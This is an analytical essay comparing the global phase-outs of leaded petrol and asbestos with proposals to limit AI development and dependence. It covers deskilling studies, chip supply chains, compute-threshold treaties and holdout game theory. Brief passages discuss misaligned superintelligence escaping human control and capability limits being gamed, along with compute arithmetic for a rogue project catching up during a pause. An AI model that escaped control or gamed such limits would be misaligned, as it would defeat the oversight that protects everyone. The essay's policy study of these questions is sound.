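The catalytic converter gave carmakers and regulators a reason to get rid of lead, whatever they thought of its effects on health. Asbestos had no equivalent, yet American use fell by more than 99 per cent. A new technology that can't tolerate the old product is therefore very helpful but not essential. The converter also didn't make every driver switch. According to *The Phase-Out of Leaded Gasoline in the EU*, some drivers kept buying leaded petrol even though unleaded made little difference to the maintenance costs of cars without converters.

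When a product has few suppliers, a government or court has fewer of them to stop. Brazil's Supreme Court needed to deal with only one mine. Innospec fits this pattern least well, because it dominated the TEL trade and still went on selling for two decades. Asbestos mining also became concentrated without ending. Allen and colleagues count 20 producing countries in 1980 and six in 2013, four of which mined 99 per cent of the total.

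State ownership does not seem to explain consistently which countries were slow to act. It might explain Algeria's delay, since the government would have had to stop its own company from selling leaded petrol. But Saudi Arabia's refineries also belonged largely to the state, and UNEP lists the country as lead-free from 2001. In Brazil, private ownership did not make the asbestos mine any easier to close.

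Lawsuits probably drove American manufacturers away from asbestos, but they can't have mattered much for leaded petrol, because nobody can trace one child's lead poisoning to one refinery. The same difficulty explains why victims of leaded petrol rarely organised, while asbestos victims often shared an employer and a distinctive disease. Leaded petrol still ended first, so neither lawsuits nor organised victims are necessary to end the use of a product. They seem to matter most when no industry has its own reason to want the product gone.

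The consensus rule has kept chrysotile off Annex III, but it doesn't explain why people still buy it. TEL was still sold after it was listed, and seventy countries have banned asbestos without waiting for chrysotile to be listed.

A stronger treaty might do more. Europe wrote one for lead, the 1998 Aarhus Protocol on Heavy Metals, which required its members to limit lead in petrol to 0.013 grams per litre, with up to ten years' grace in special conditions. According to UNEP, only 13 countries had ratified it by December 2002, and it needed 16 to take effect. The European Union had by then banned leaded petrol under its own law, so the protocol can't explain why most of western Europe stopped using it.

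### What a ban costs

Governments that resist an asbestos ban often say it would hurt the economy. Allen and colleagues tested this by comparing economic growth before and after bans with growth over the same years in countries without one. Statisticians call this difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the model is:

growth = country effect + year effect + β × ban + remainder

The country effect allows for some countries always growing faster than others, and the year effect allows for events such as a world recession. "Ban" is 1 in years when a country has a ban and 0 otherwise, so β is the change in growth that goes with a ban.

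The main estimate of β, the difference in annual growth under a ban, was −0.012. If 0.01 stands for one percentage point, growth was 1.2 points a year lower. This difference is not statistically significant, as chance alone would produce one at least that large about 30 per cent of the time. For countries that had produced asbestos, the estimate was slightly positive and even less certain.

This is weaker evidence than campaigners suggest. The main result implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −3.5 to +1.1 points. No asbestos ban could plausibly cost a country 3 per cent of its income every year, and a realistic effect would be far too small for the method to detect. Allen and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Italy, where mining and utilities together made up only 3 per cent of the economy before the ban. *APHEDA's Study*, a news item from an Australian union aid organisation,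 nevertheless says the research confirmed that countries would not lose income. A better reason to expect a small national cost is that asbestos is a tiny part of almost any economy, including Russia's.

The harm to a mining town can be much larger. Allen and colleagues studied the two regions of Quebec that contained Canada's last mines. After the mines closed, employment fell from 156,000 to 147,000 in one region and from 226,000 to about 219,000 in the other, and both recovered within two years. But the mines employed only a few hundred people by the time they closed, so they can't account for most of the 16,000 lost jobs, and we can't infer much from the recovery about what happened to the miners. Minaçu in Brazil is a better guide because the town itself depended on the mine.

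Continuing to use asbestos is expensive too, though the expense comes later. Allen and colleagues cite estimates that the United States spends $1.9 billion a year on treating mesothelioma, $3.0 billion on dealing with asbestos in buildings and $2.3 billion on litigation. The total is about twelve times the price of the world's yearly supply of chrysotile at Russian export prices. The countries still using asbestos in 2013 had already used more than twice as much as the United States ever did, but they may end up paying less because their medical and legal costs are lower. For Cambodia, a study described by APHEDA estimates that a ban would bring $4 in health benefits for every $1 spent.

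### Why some countries stopped earlier than others

Richer countries are more likely to ban asbestos, according to research reported by ILCN, a lung cancer news service. But there are many exceptions. Ivory Coast banned asbestos in 1996 and Djibouti in 1999, decades before Canada and the United States. According to UNEP's survey, Guatemala banned leaded petrol in 1991, while a fifth of the petrol sold in Greece was still leaded in 2001. Nicaragua sold only leaded petrol in 1995 and only unleaded in 1997. The Pacific island of Nauru stopped buying leaded petrol in 1999 because unleaded was cheaper.

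Countries that started later often finished faster. Allen and colleagues measured how long asbestos use took to fall to a quarter of its peak. It took 25 years in Britain, where use peaked in 1960, and four in Chile, where it peaked in 1995. Across 49 countries, including 11 where use had not yet fallen that far, each year later that use peaked raised the chance of reaching that level in any given year by about 4 per cent, so a country that peaked 20 years later was about 2.3 times as likely to reach it. Latecomers could buy substitutes that others had already developed. Dates before 1970 are rough because the data for that period cover only every tenth year.

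Deaths at home also seem to make a ban more likely. Chimed-Ochir, Rath and colleagues (2022), in *Must countries shoulder the burden of mesothelioma to ban asbestos?*, studied 198 countries. The odds of a ban were 14 times higher in countries that reported mesothelioma deaths to WHO, and rose by a further 26 per cent for each extra yearly death per million people. A 14-fold rise in odds would turn a 10 per cent chance of a ban into a 61 per cent chance. Some of this must reflect wealth, since diagnosing mesothelioma requires good hospitals. But if governments wait for deaths at home, countries that began using asbestos recently may not ban it for decades.

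Bans may also come when an industry is already weak. *Recent Mortality from Pleural Mesothelioma, Historical Patterns of Asbestos Use* (Nishikawa, Takahashi and colleagues, 2008) found that countries with bans cut their use about twice as fast as others, but that the decline had begun before the bans. The United States and Canada fit this pattern. A ban can end a trade that is already declining, but it does not account for all of the faster decline.

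Danielle Cooper's *Leaded Vehicular Fuel and the Global Effort to Eliminate Lead Poisoning* found that the countries still using leaded petrol in 2006 and 2010 were more corrupt and less democratic than the rest. Innospec's bribes make a link with corruption plausible, but only six countries still used leaded petrol by January 2011, and several were in turmoil. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of corruption from that of war.

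Comparing the two substances is a better test, because bad government should delay both bans. Algeria banned asbestos in 2009, 12 years before it gave up leaded petrol. Iraq banned asbestos in 2016, when *Countries where Leaded Petrol is Possibly Still Sold for Road Use* (Taylor, Wira and colleagues, 2016) still listed it among the last three possible sellers of leaded petrol. By contrast, UNEP listed Kazakhstan and India as free of leaded petrol in 2002, but Kazakhstan still mines chrysotile and India still makes roofs from it.

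These countries were not slow about everything. Algeria and Iraq had refineries that were hard to convert to unleaded petrol, Kazakhstan has an asbestos mine, and India has factories that make asbestos sheet. What a country stood to lose from each ban explains the order in which countries acted better than its wealth or the general quality of its government does.

### Why these two cases are remembered

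The end of leaded petrol has become a model for other campaigns. Health Policy Watch's *Global campaign that ended leaded petrol can provide lessons* describes UN officials applying its lessons to fossil fuels. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* says the same pace "could be replicated in other important areas".

People remember the campaign against leaded petrol because it went well, so anyone who judges similar partnerships by it will expect too much. An American official told EPA's evaluators, "Lead was perfect: we had the science and the technology." The partnership behind the campaign also had a reputation as one of the most effective of its kind. The evaluators found that specialists had no strong sense of how well such partnerships work in general.

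The campaign against chrysotile has been less successful than the one against leaded petrol, but people remember both for some of the same reasons. Researchers proved that both products kill, and manufacturers found substitutes for most uses of both. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether a campaign could succeed without proof or without a substitute. The exceptions suggest substitutes matter a lot. For example, small aircraft still burn leaded fuel because no unleaded fuel is yet widely available for them.

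Proof took a long time to have any effect. *Asbestos and disease* (Järvholm and Burdorf, 2024) dates the first published warnings about asbestos at work to the 1930s and the first bans to the early 1970s. In 1940 nobody could have known which of the products then under suspicion would prove as dangerous as asbestos. Some were presumably harmless, and others may have done harm that nobody traced. Neither group appears in a history of successful bans, so these two cases can't show how often early warnings are right or how often governments act on them.

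The two cases show that a worldwide phase-out can take decades even with proof of harm and a workable substitute. Phasing out a product that lacked these would probably take longer, unless its harm were so sudden and obvious that governments acted at once. Neither case tests that exception, because lead and asbestos injured people slowly.

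## AI in 2026: who depends on it, who supplies it and what limits are proposed

A person, firm or state depends on AI if giving it up would cause them serious loss. By late 2026 AI is widely used, but there is much less evidence of dependence. Three American companies sell the strongest models, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but anyone can download and keep a somewhat weaker model. The main proposals for worldwide limits would restrict building more capable systems but leave people free to depend on existing ones.

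### How many people and firms use AI

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running survey of American employees, found in August 2026 that 53 per cent used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent every day. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American workplaces use AI, rising to more than 60 per cent in computing and publishing.

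These figures don't show what would happen if AI disappeared, since someone who has a chatbot polish every email could still write emails alone. In May, 65 per cent of employees in organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it made them more productive, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort.

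Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 55 per cent of workers did not use AI regularly. The 9 per cent who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If many workers already depend on AI, they are probably in this group. To find out whether workers depend on it, researchers have to take AI away from people or study what happens when it fails.

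### What people can do without it

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had started using such software for some examinations. Before then, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of patients examined without the software. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes this as a signal that needs further testing, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison.

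If the two groups of patients had been alike, the doctors would have missed adenomas in about one patient in 17. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a research review, notes that the groups differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.

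A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7 per cent of patients before using the software and in 30.0 per cent after giving it up. The trial could have missed a modest loss, since its margin of error allows for a fall to about 26 per cent.

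Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once they stop using the software. If so, a clinic that stopped using it would have a difficult few months but no lasting damage.

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from that of a busier clinic. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave randomly chosen people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the better-controlled of two experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the last three problems and the others solved 77 per cent. Among the AI users, those who had mostly asked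 for answers solved 65 per cent and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But they had chosen how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

The experiment shows that using AI for 15 minutes can slightly weaken people's unaided work immediately afterwards, but not how long the effect lasts. The participants had little reason to try hard, because their pay did not depend on correct answers.

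In Oh, Lee and colleagues' *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten heavy users in South Korea went without AI for four working days. They put off some tasks, gave up others and accepted lower standards in the rest. One, a junior developer, described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some found colleagues more helpful than AI and felt their work was more their own. Oh and colleagues selected people who scored high on a test of dependence, so the study describes dependence but doesn't show how common it is.

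Older tools have had mixed effects on their users' skills. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, dozens of classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Pilots who rely on automation keep their manual skills but get worse at diagnosing faults and deciding what to do next. AI that writes and reasons for its users may affect them more like autopilots than calculators, but nobody has followed users for long enough to know.

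### What firms can do without it

Software developers may be the workers least willing to give up AI. METR (2026), an American group that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which 57 developers listed tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

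Unwillingness to work without AI is weaker evidence of dependence than inability. In a separate survey by METR (2026), people typically estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they knew that developers had previously overestimated how much AI helped them. If a firm's developers really were twice as productive with AI, the firm would need twice as many of them to do the same work without it, which would be a serious loss even if they could all still program.

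Outages give a more direct test. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared a record of AI failures with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new programs fell to about two thirds of normal. It was about as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already running traded as usual because, Wu explains, they have to act within milliseconds and can't wait several seconds for an AI model to answer.

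These traders depended on AI to build software but not to run it. A permanent shutdown would affect them differently than a temporary outage, because a developer who expects the service back tomorrow may find it easier to wait than to write the code by hand. Wu also cites a study of customer-support workers who, after several months with an AI assistant, kept up their faster pace when it was down, apparently because they had learned from it. A firm that has replaced its support workers with AI would have nobody to take over if the AI stopped working.

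### What states would lose

In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of Italian software developers, found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work, although they closed fewer of the issues on their task lists. Less experienced developers did better. The study can't show what effect a ban would have in 2026, because ChatGPT was then only a few months old and much less capable than today's models, and other AI tools remained available.

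The American economy now relies heavily on AI spending. Lichtenberg, citing the investment bank Goldman Sachs, reports that spending on AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 per cent of GDP. Some of that money pays for imports, so the effect on American output is smaller. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have on its normal trend. In November 2026, when total American employment fell by 6,000, this construction work was one of the few areas still growing.

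A sudden halt to building data centres would therefore hurt the United States even if no office worker needed AI. Here the country depends on the construction boom, and many of the jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

There is little public evidence of how much armed forces depend on AI. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using models made by Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on their military use. He gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out, and Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. The six-month phase-out suggests that the department could not replace the models immediately. But it could turn to OpenAI or another supplier, so the episode is better evidence of dependence on one company than of dependence on AI.

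### The supply chain from machines to models

A firm that uses AI over the internet relies on a long chain of suppliers. Chipmakers print the circuits of AI chips onto silicon with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, then pair the chips with fast memory. Data-centre owners connect thousands of these chips, developers train models on them, and customers pay to use the models.

| Layer | Who controls it | Main countries |
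|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | One company, ASML | Netherlands, with essential parts from Germany and the United States |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Three companies: TSMC, which makes most AI chips, Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Fast memory for AI chips | Mainly three companies: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States |
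| Chip design | Nvidia leads, with AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei among its rivals | United States, China |
| Data centres | A few very large cloud companies and many smaller owners | United States, then China |
| Strongest models, sold as a service | Three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | United States |
| Open-weight models | Many developers, and anyone who has a copy | The best come from China, but copies are everywhere |

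Data centres are the hardest layer to count. Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their sample and China about 15 per cent, but the sample covered at most about a fifth of the world's total.

China has been trying to do without foreign suppliers. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI chips with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. ASML's monopoly on these machines may not last, and an AI limit that relied on that monopoly could stop working within years.

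Control is weakest over open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. A company that sells a model as a service can switch it off for every customer, but it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a developer adjusts in training, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it at a useful speed takes something like a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Many companies can afford to buy or rent such a server. A government could stop new chips from reaching them, but the chips they already had would keep working for years.

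### How models cross borders

American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs call the use of these models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models as an alternative.

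If the chairs' estimate of how long removal would take is right, these firms have already begun to depend on the models. But the estimate is only a warning from politicians who want the firms to stop. A company that has built its product around one model may be able to switch to another fairly easily, or may have to retest everything the model does.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover companies that install restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreigners who use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Companies must register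 exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption for public technology reflects the fact that China can't take back models it has already released. An American firm could keep its copy of a Chinese model whatever Beijing decided. The controls could still affect the firm later if it had counted on getting future Chinese models and the controls made developers less willing to publish them.

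### Proposals for worldwide limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control.

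Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A developer shows the model a passage and records the probability *p* that it gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. Over *N* of them:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. The measure is attractive because it takes little compute to calculate and has fallen steadily as developers trained larger models.

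Anthropic replied four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. This objection is convincing because a model can become much better at running a business or breaking into computers without predicting ordinary text any better. A company could therefore stay within the limit while building the abilities that worry people. The two companies disagree about the measure, but neither has ruled out a limit.

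The proposal would need the consent of every company able to build leading models, including those in China. Unless governments backed the proposal, a company could refuse to join or leave when a limit became expensive.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, proposes much stricter limits. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The treaty would also ban research that could make powerful AI possible with less computing power.

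To enforce this, governments would track AI chips and supervise every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so they would need about five years to reach the prohibited level. Someone with an unsupervised cluster therefore couldn't train a forbidden model in a reasonable time, unless better methods reduced the computation required.

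MIRI wants the United States and China to lead the agreement. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would also have to cooperate, since most new AI chips depend on their factories or machines. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

Both proposals seek to limit the building of more capable systems. MIRI's draft deliberately preserves access to existing AI applications, and the server of eight H200s described above would fall below its threshold for supervision. Under either plan, hospitals could continue using AI for colonoscopy, firms could replace more of their staff with current models, and dependence could keep growing. The congressional chairs want to reduce dependence only on Chinese models, which they would replace with American ones.

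*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* comes closer to addressing dependence. It recommends that people regularly practise any skill they want to keep without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. A hospital could start this immediately without anyone else's agreement, but its work would be slower during the practice.

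## What holdout states and exporters would mean for halting AI dependence

Each country that gave up leaded petrol protected its own people straight away. That is an encouraging precedent for hospitals, which can keep their doctors practised at working without AI whatever other countries do. But it is a poor one for armies and exporting firms, which may lose to rivals that keep using AI, and for any danger that a single country could bring on everyone.

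### The argument from precedent

Someone who hopes for a worldwide halt could argue as follows:

1. Leaded petrol was cheap, profitable and on sale almost everywhere.
2. Every country stopped selling it for road vehicles, although no worldwide treaty required this and some of the last users were in turmoil.
3. AI resembles leaded petrol in the respects that made this possible.
4. The world could therefore end its dependence on AI.

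A pessimist could use the same history:

1. Leaded petrol took five decades to disappear, although replacing the lead cost at most about two cents a litre.
2. Asbestos is still on sale more than four decades after the first national ban.
3. AI would be harder to give up than either, and its worst harms could arrive much sooner.
4. A worldwide halt would therefore come too late, if it came at all.

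The history is sound in both versions. The comparison with AI is the weak step, and few people have examined it closely.

Writers who compare AI to lead or asbestos usually do so to condemn it. In *AI and Gasoline*, Weinstein (2026) says that companies chose tetraethyl lead for profit although they knew of its dangers and of alternatives, and sees "very much the same kind of corporate mindset" in AI companies. Weinstein also thinks AI serves purposes that "nobody really needs and everyone could live without". If that were true, giving up AI would be easy and there would be no dependence to halt.

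In Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)*, Cory Doctorow calls AI "the asbestos we're shoveling into the walls of our high-tech society". He complains that AI produces vast amounts of computer code, which someone then has to maintain. This comparison is closer to the problem of dependence, because asbestos stays in a building long after a ban, and a firm that stopped using AI would still have all the code AI had written for it. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* draws a gloomier parallel with plastics, which are now so common that living entirely without them is impossible.

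The debate over whether people can stop a technology has mostly used examples other than leaded petrol and asbestos. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argues that "the world doesn't pursue every technology—it barely pursues any technologies". She lists nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning among the valuable technologies that people have held back. She concludes that people make real choices "in the face of economic forces that are feebler than commonly thought".

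Her list leaves out leaded petrol and asbestos. So does a longer one, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, although it includes the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer. The omission makes sense because most entries are technologies that people held back before coming to rely on them. Refusing to clone people is easier than refitting every old refinery. These lists therefore support limits on building stronger AI better than they support giving up AI that people already use.

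The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, take the opposite view. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that governments can delay a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages, but say that "forgoing the technology entirely seems to be beyond our capabilities". They respond to some of Grace's examples, arguing that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do the same job, and that cloning would take decades to give any country an edge.

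Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely disagreements about the history of technology, as this one is. Critics of Mechanize also object to its fatalism. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, writes that Mechanize's argument "completely denies agency" and ignores the chance that humanity will get better at acting together. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, thinks societies can choose which technologies to develop faster.

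Barnett and colleagues write that restricting a technology is easy when good substitutes are available. Leaded petrol doesn't refute their argument, since it had a cheap substitute and gave no country a lasting advantage. Chrysotile is harder to reconcile with it, because about a million tonnes still go into buildings every year despite affordable substitutes.

### When one holdout spoils the result

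Economists use the term "public good" for something that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it, such as clean air. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three ways in which separate contributions can combine into one:

- simple sum: total = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- weakest link: total = the smallest of the *x*'s
- best shot: total = the largest of the *x*'s

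A chain follows the weakest-link rule, because it is only as strong as its worst link. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applies similar categories to countries, and a review of the book (Anomaly, 2009) gives examples. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of many countries' efforts, so Monaco can stay out without much effect. Wiping out polio requires every country to take part. A single country could deflect an asteroid for everyone.

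Suppose ten equal countries each cause a tenth of some harm, and nine of them stop.

| | Nobody stops | Nine of ten stop | All ten stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive harm | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Weakest-link harm | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Risk of a worldwide disaster, if each country that continues has a 10% chance of causing one | 65% | 10% | 0 |
| The same risk, if each has a 90% chance | Almost 100% | 90% | 0 |

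The last two rows assume that the countries' chances are independent, so that with *n* countries continuing and a chance *p* for each:

risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A holdout defeats the purpose of an agreement only if a single country is very likely to cause the disaster by itself. Anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has good reason to insist on stopping every project. But someone who thinks each project has a 10 per cent chance of causing the disaster should value a partial agreement highly, because it removes most of the risk.

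The harm from leaded petrol and chrysotile grows with the amount used, and most of it falls on the country that uses them. When Japan cut the lead in its petrol, people in Japan benefited regardless of what Algeria did. This helps explain why leaded petrol could end, and why many countries could ban asbestos, without a worldwide agreement.

Hirshleifer showed that people tend to neglect weakest-link problems less than ordinary public goods, because nobody can leave the work to others when every contribution is essential. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with volunteers and found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule.

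But the volunteers all gained from success, and some governments may not think they would. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect AI companies and countries to spend too little on safety because they pay the full cost of precautions that benefit everyone. That account fits a government that fears AI but hopes others will deal with it, but it doesn't fit Russia's position on chrysotile, because Russia doesn't want chrysotile restricted at all.

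### Which AI harms stay at home

Lost skills mostly harm the country that loses them. If Polish doctors get worse at finding growths without software, Norwegian patients are no worse off. A country that keeps training people to work without AI gets nearly all the benefit itself, so it doesn't need a treaty to do this.

Competition complicates this. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that let AI decide, and governments that rely on people for defence or administration fall behind those that don't. They write: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." They also expect firms and students to stop investing in skills that AI looks likely to replace,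 so dependence can begin before AI can do the job.

A national ban would keep Indian makers of asbestos roofing sheets from losing customers to rivals that still use asbestos, because their main competitors are also in India. A software company or a bank may have competitors all over the world. If its government banned AI, it could lose customers to companies in countries that had not, and those countries would gain from holding out.

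Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, and there is still little evidence that firms are failing because they kept people in charge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A worldwide limit on stronger systems would make that assumption false. But firms would still compete to get the most out of the models they already had, so the limit would ease the pressure without ending it.

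An AI system that escaped human control would be the clearest case of a harm that crosses borders. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, observes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that "misaligned superintelligence does not respect borders", where "misaligned" means pursuing aims that people don't share. A country that had given up AI entirely would be as exposed as the one that built the system.

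### Four points of comparison

| | Leaded petrol | Chrysotile | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the substitute | At most about 2 cents a litre, plus refinery upgrades | Perhaps tens of dollars a roof | Little for some tasks, extra staff for others |
| Penalty for stopping first | Almost none | Small | Possibly large, in trade and in war |
| Control over supply | One dominant maker of TEL | A few mining companies in four countries | Very few makers of advanced chips, but models that anyone can copy |
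| Exports by states that restrict use at home | Britain, until 2020 | Brazil, after its 2017 ban | Possible for both online services and downloadable models |

**Cost of the substitute.** Barnett and colleagues think AI has no substitute, because machines could in principle do any task and would do most of them more cheaply than people. That may become true of future systems, but whether the systems of 2026 have a substitute depends on the task. The Norwegian doctors managed just as well after giving up their software, but a firm that relied on AI to write code might have to hire many more developers. The cost also depends on what an agreement forbids. If it forbids only stronger models, people can use the models they already have instead.

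Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test because they have no substitute, and say that many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. But only nine countries have them today, so a uniquely powerful technology does not always spread everywhere. This partial success would be enough for a harm that adds up across countries, but not for one that a single country could cause.

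**Penalty for stopping first.** A country that gave up leaded petrol early paid slightly more for fuel, and no rival gained from its decision. According to Barnett and colleagues, a country that refuses AI "will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world". How far depends on how much AI adds to growth. A country that grows by 2 per cent a year without AI, but could have grown by 3 per cent with it, is about 9 per cent poorer after ten years than it would have been. If it could have grown by 7 per cent, it is about 38 per cent poorer. A rich country might accept the smaller loss for safety, but hardly any government would choose the larger one.

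Carlsmith questions whether stopping first has to be a losing move when the danger is extinction. In his example, two countries are able to build superintelligence. If one country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. If its rival does, the chance is 60 per cent, and if both go slowly it is 10 per cent. Suppose the first country values a surviving world that it leads at 100, one that both countries share at 75, and extinction at zero. If its rival is going slowly, the choice is:

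rush = 0.5 × 100 = 50

wait = 0.9 × 75 = 67.5

Each country does best by copying its rival, whether the rival waits or rushes ahead with AI. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise suggests that AI may be a problem of assurance, in which countries would slow down if they could be sure that others would. The two obstacles it lists are that software is hard to check and that no world authority exists.

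This reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Russia's denials about chrysotile suggest that good evidence may not be enough to convince every government. The reasoning also applies only to the most advanced systems. Using AI to answer customers' letters doesn't risk extinction, so a country that gave up such uses on its own would only lose their benefits.

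**Control over supply.** The supply of advanced chips depends on even fewer companies than the supply of chrysotile does, and a chip factory is much harder to hide than a copied file. Carlsmith regards this as a significant source of leverage. His main worry is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. He cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given result has halved about every eight months. If the leading developers paused, a rogue project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in:

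8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

With a hundredth of their computing power, it would take about four and a half years.

Progress would probably be slower than this during a pause, because researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas, although AI that helps with research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could prevent the most dangerous systems from being built for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades. A delay of that length would be useful if the goal were to make AI safer during a pause, but it would fall well short of a permanent halt.

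Having few suppliers also helps only if the governments that control them want to act. Britain let Innospec keep exporting TEL for twenty years after banning leaded petrol at home. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have to give up far larger industries if they acted.

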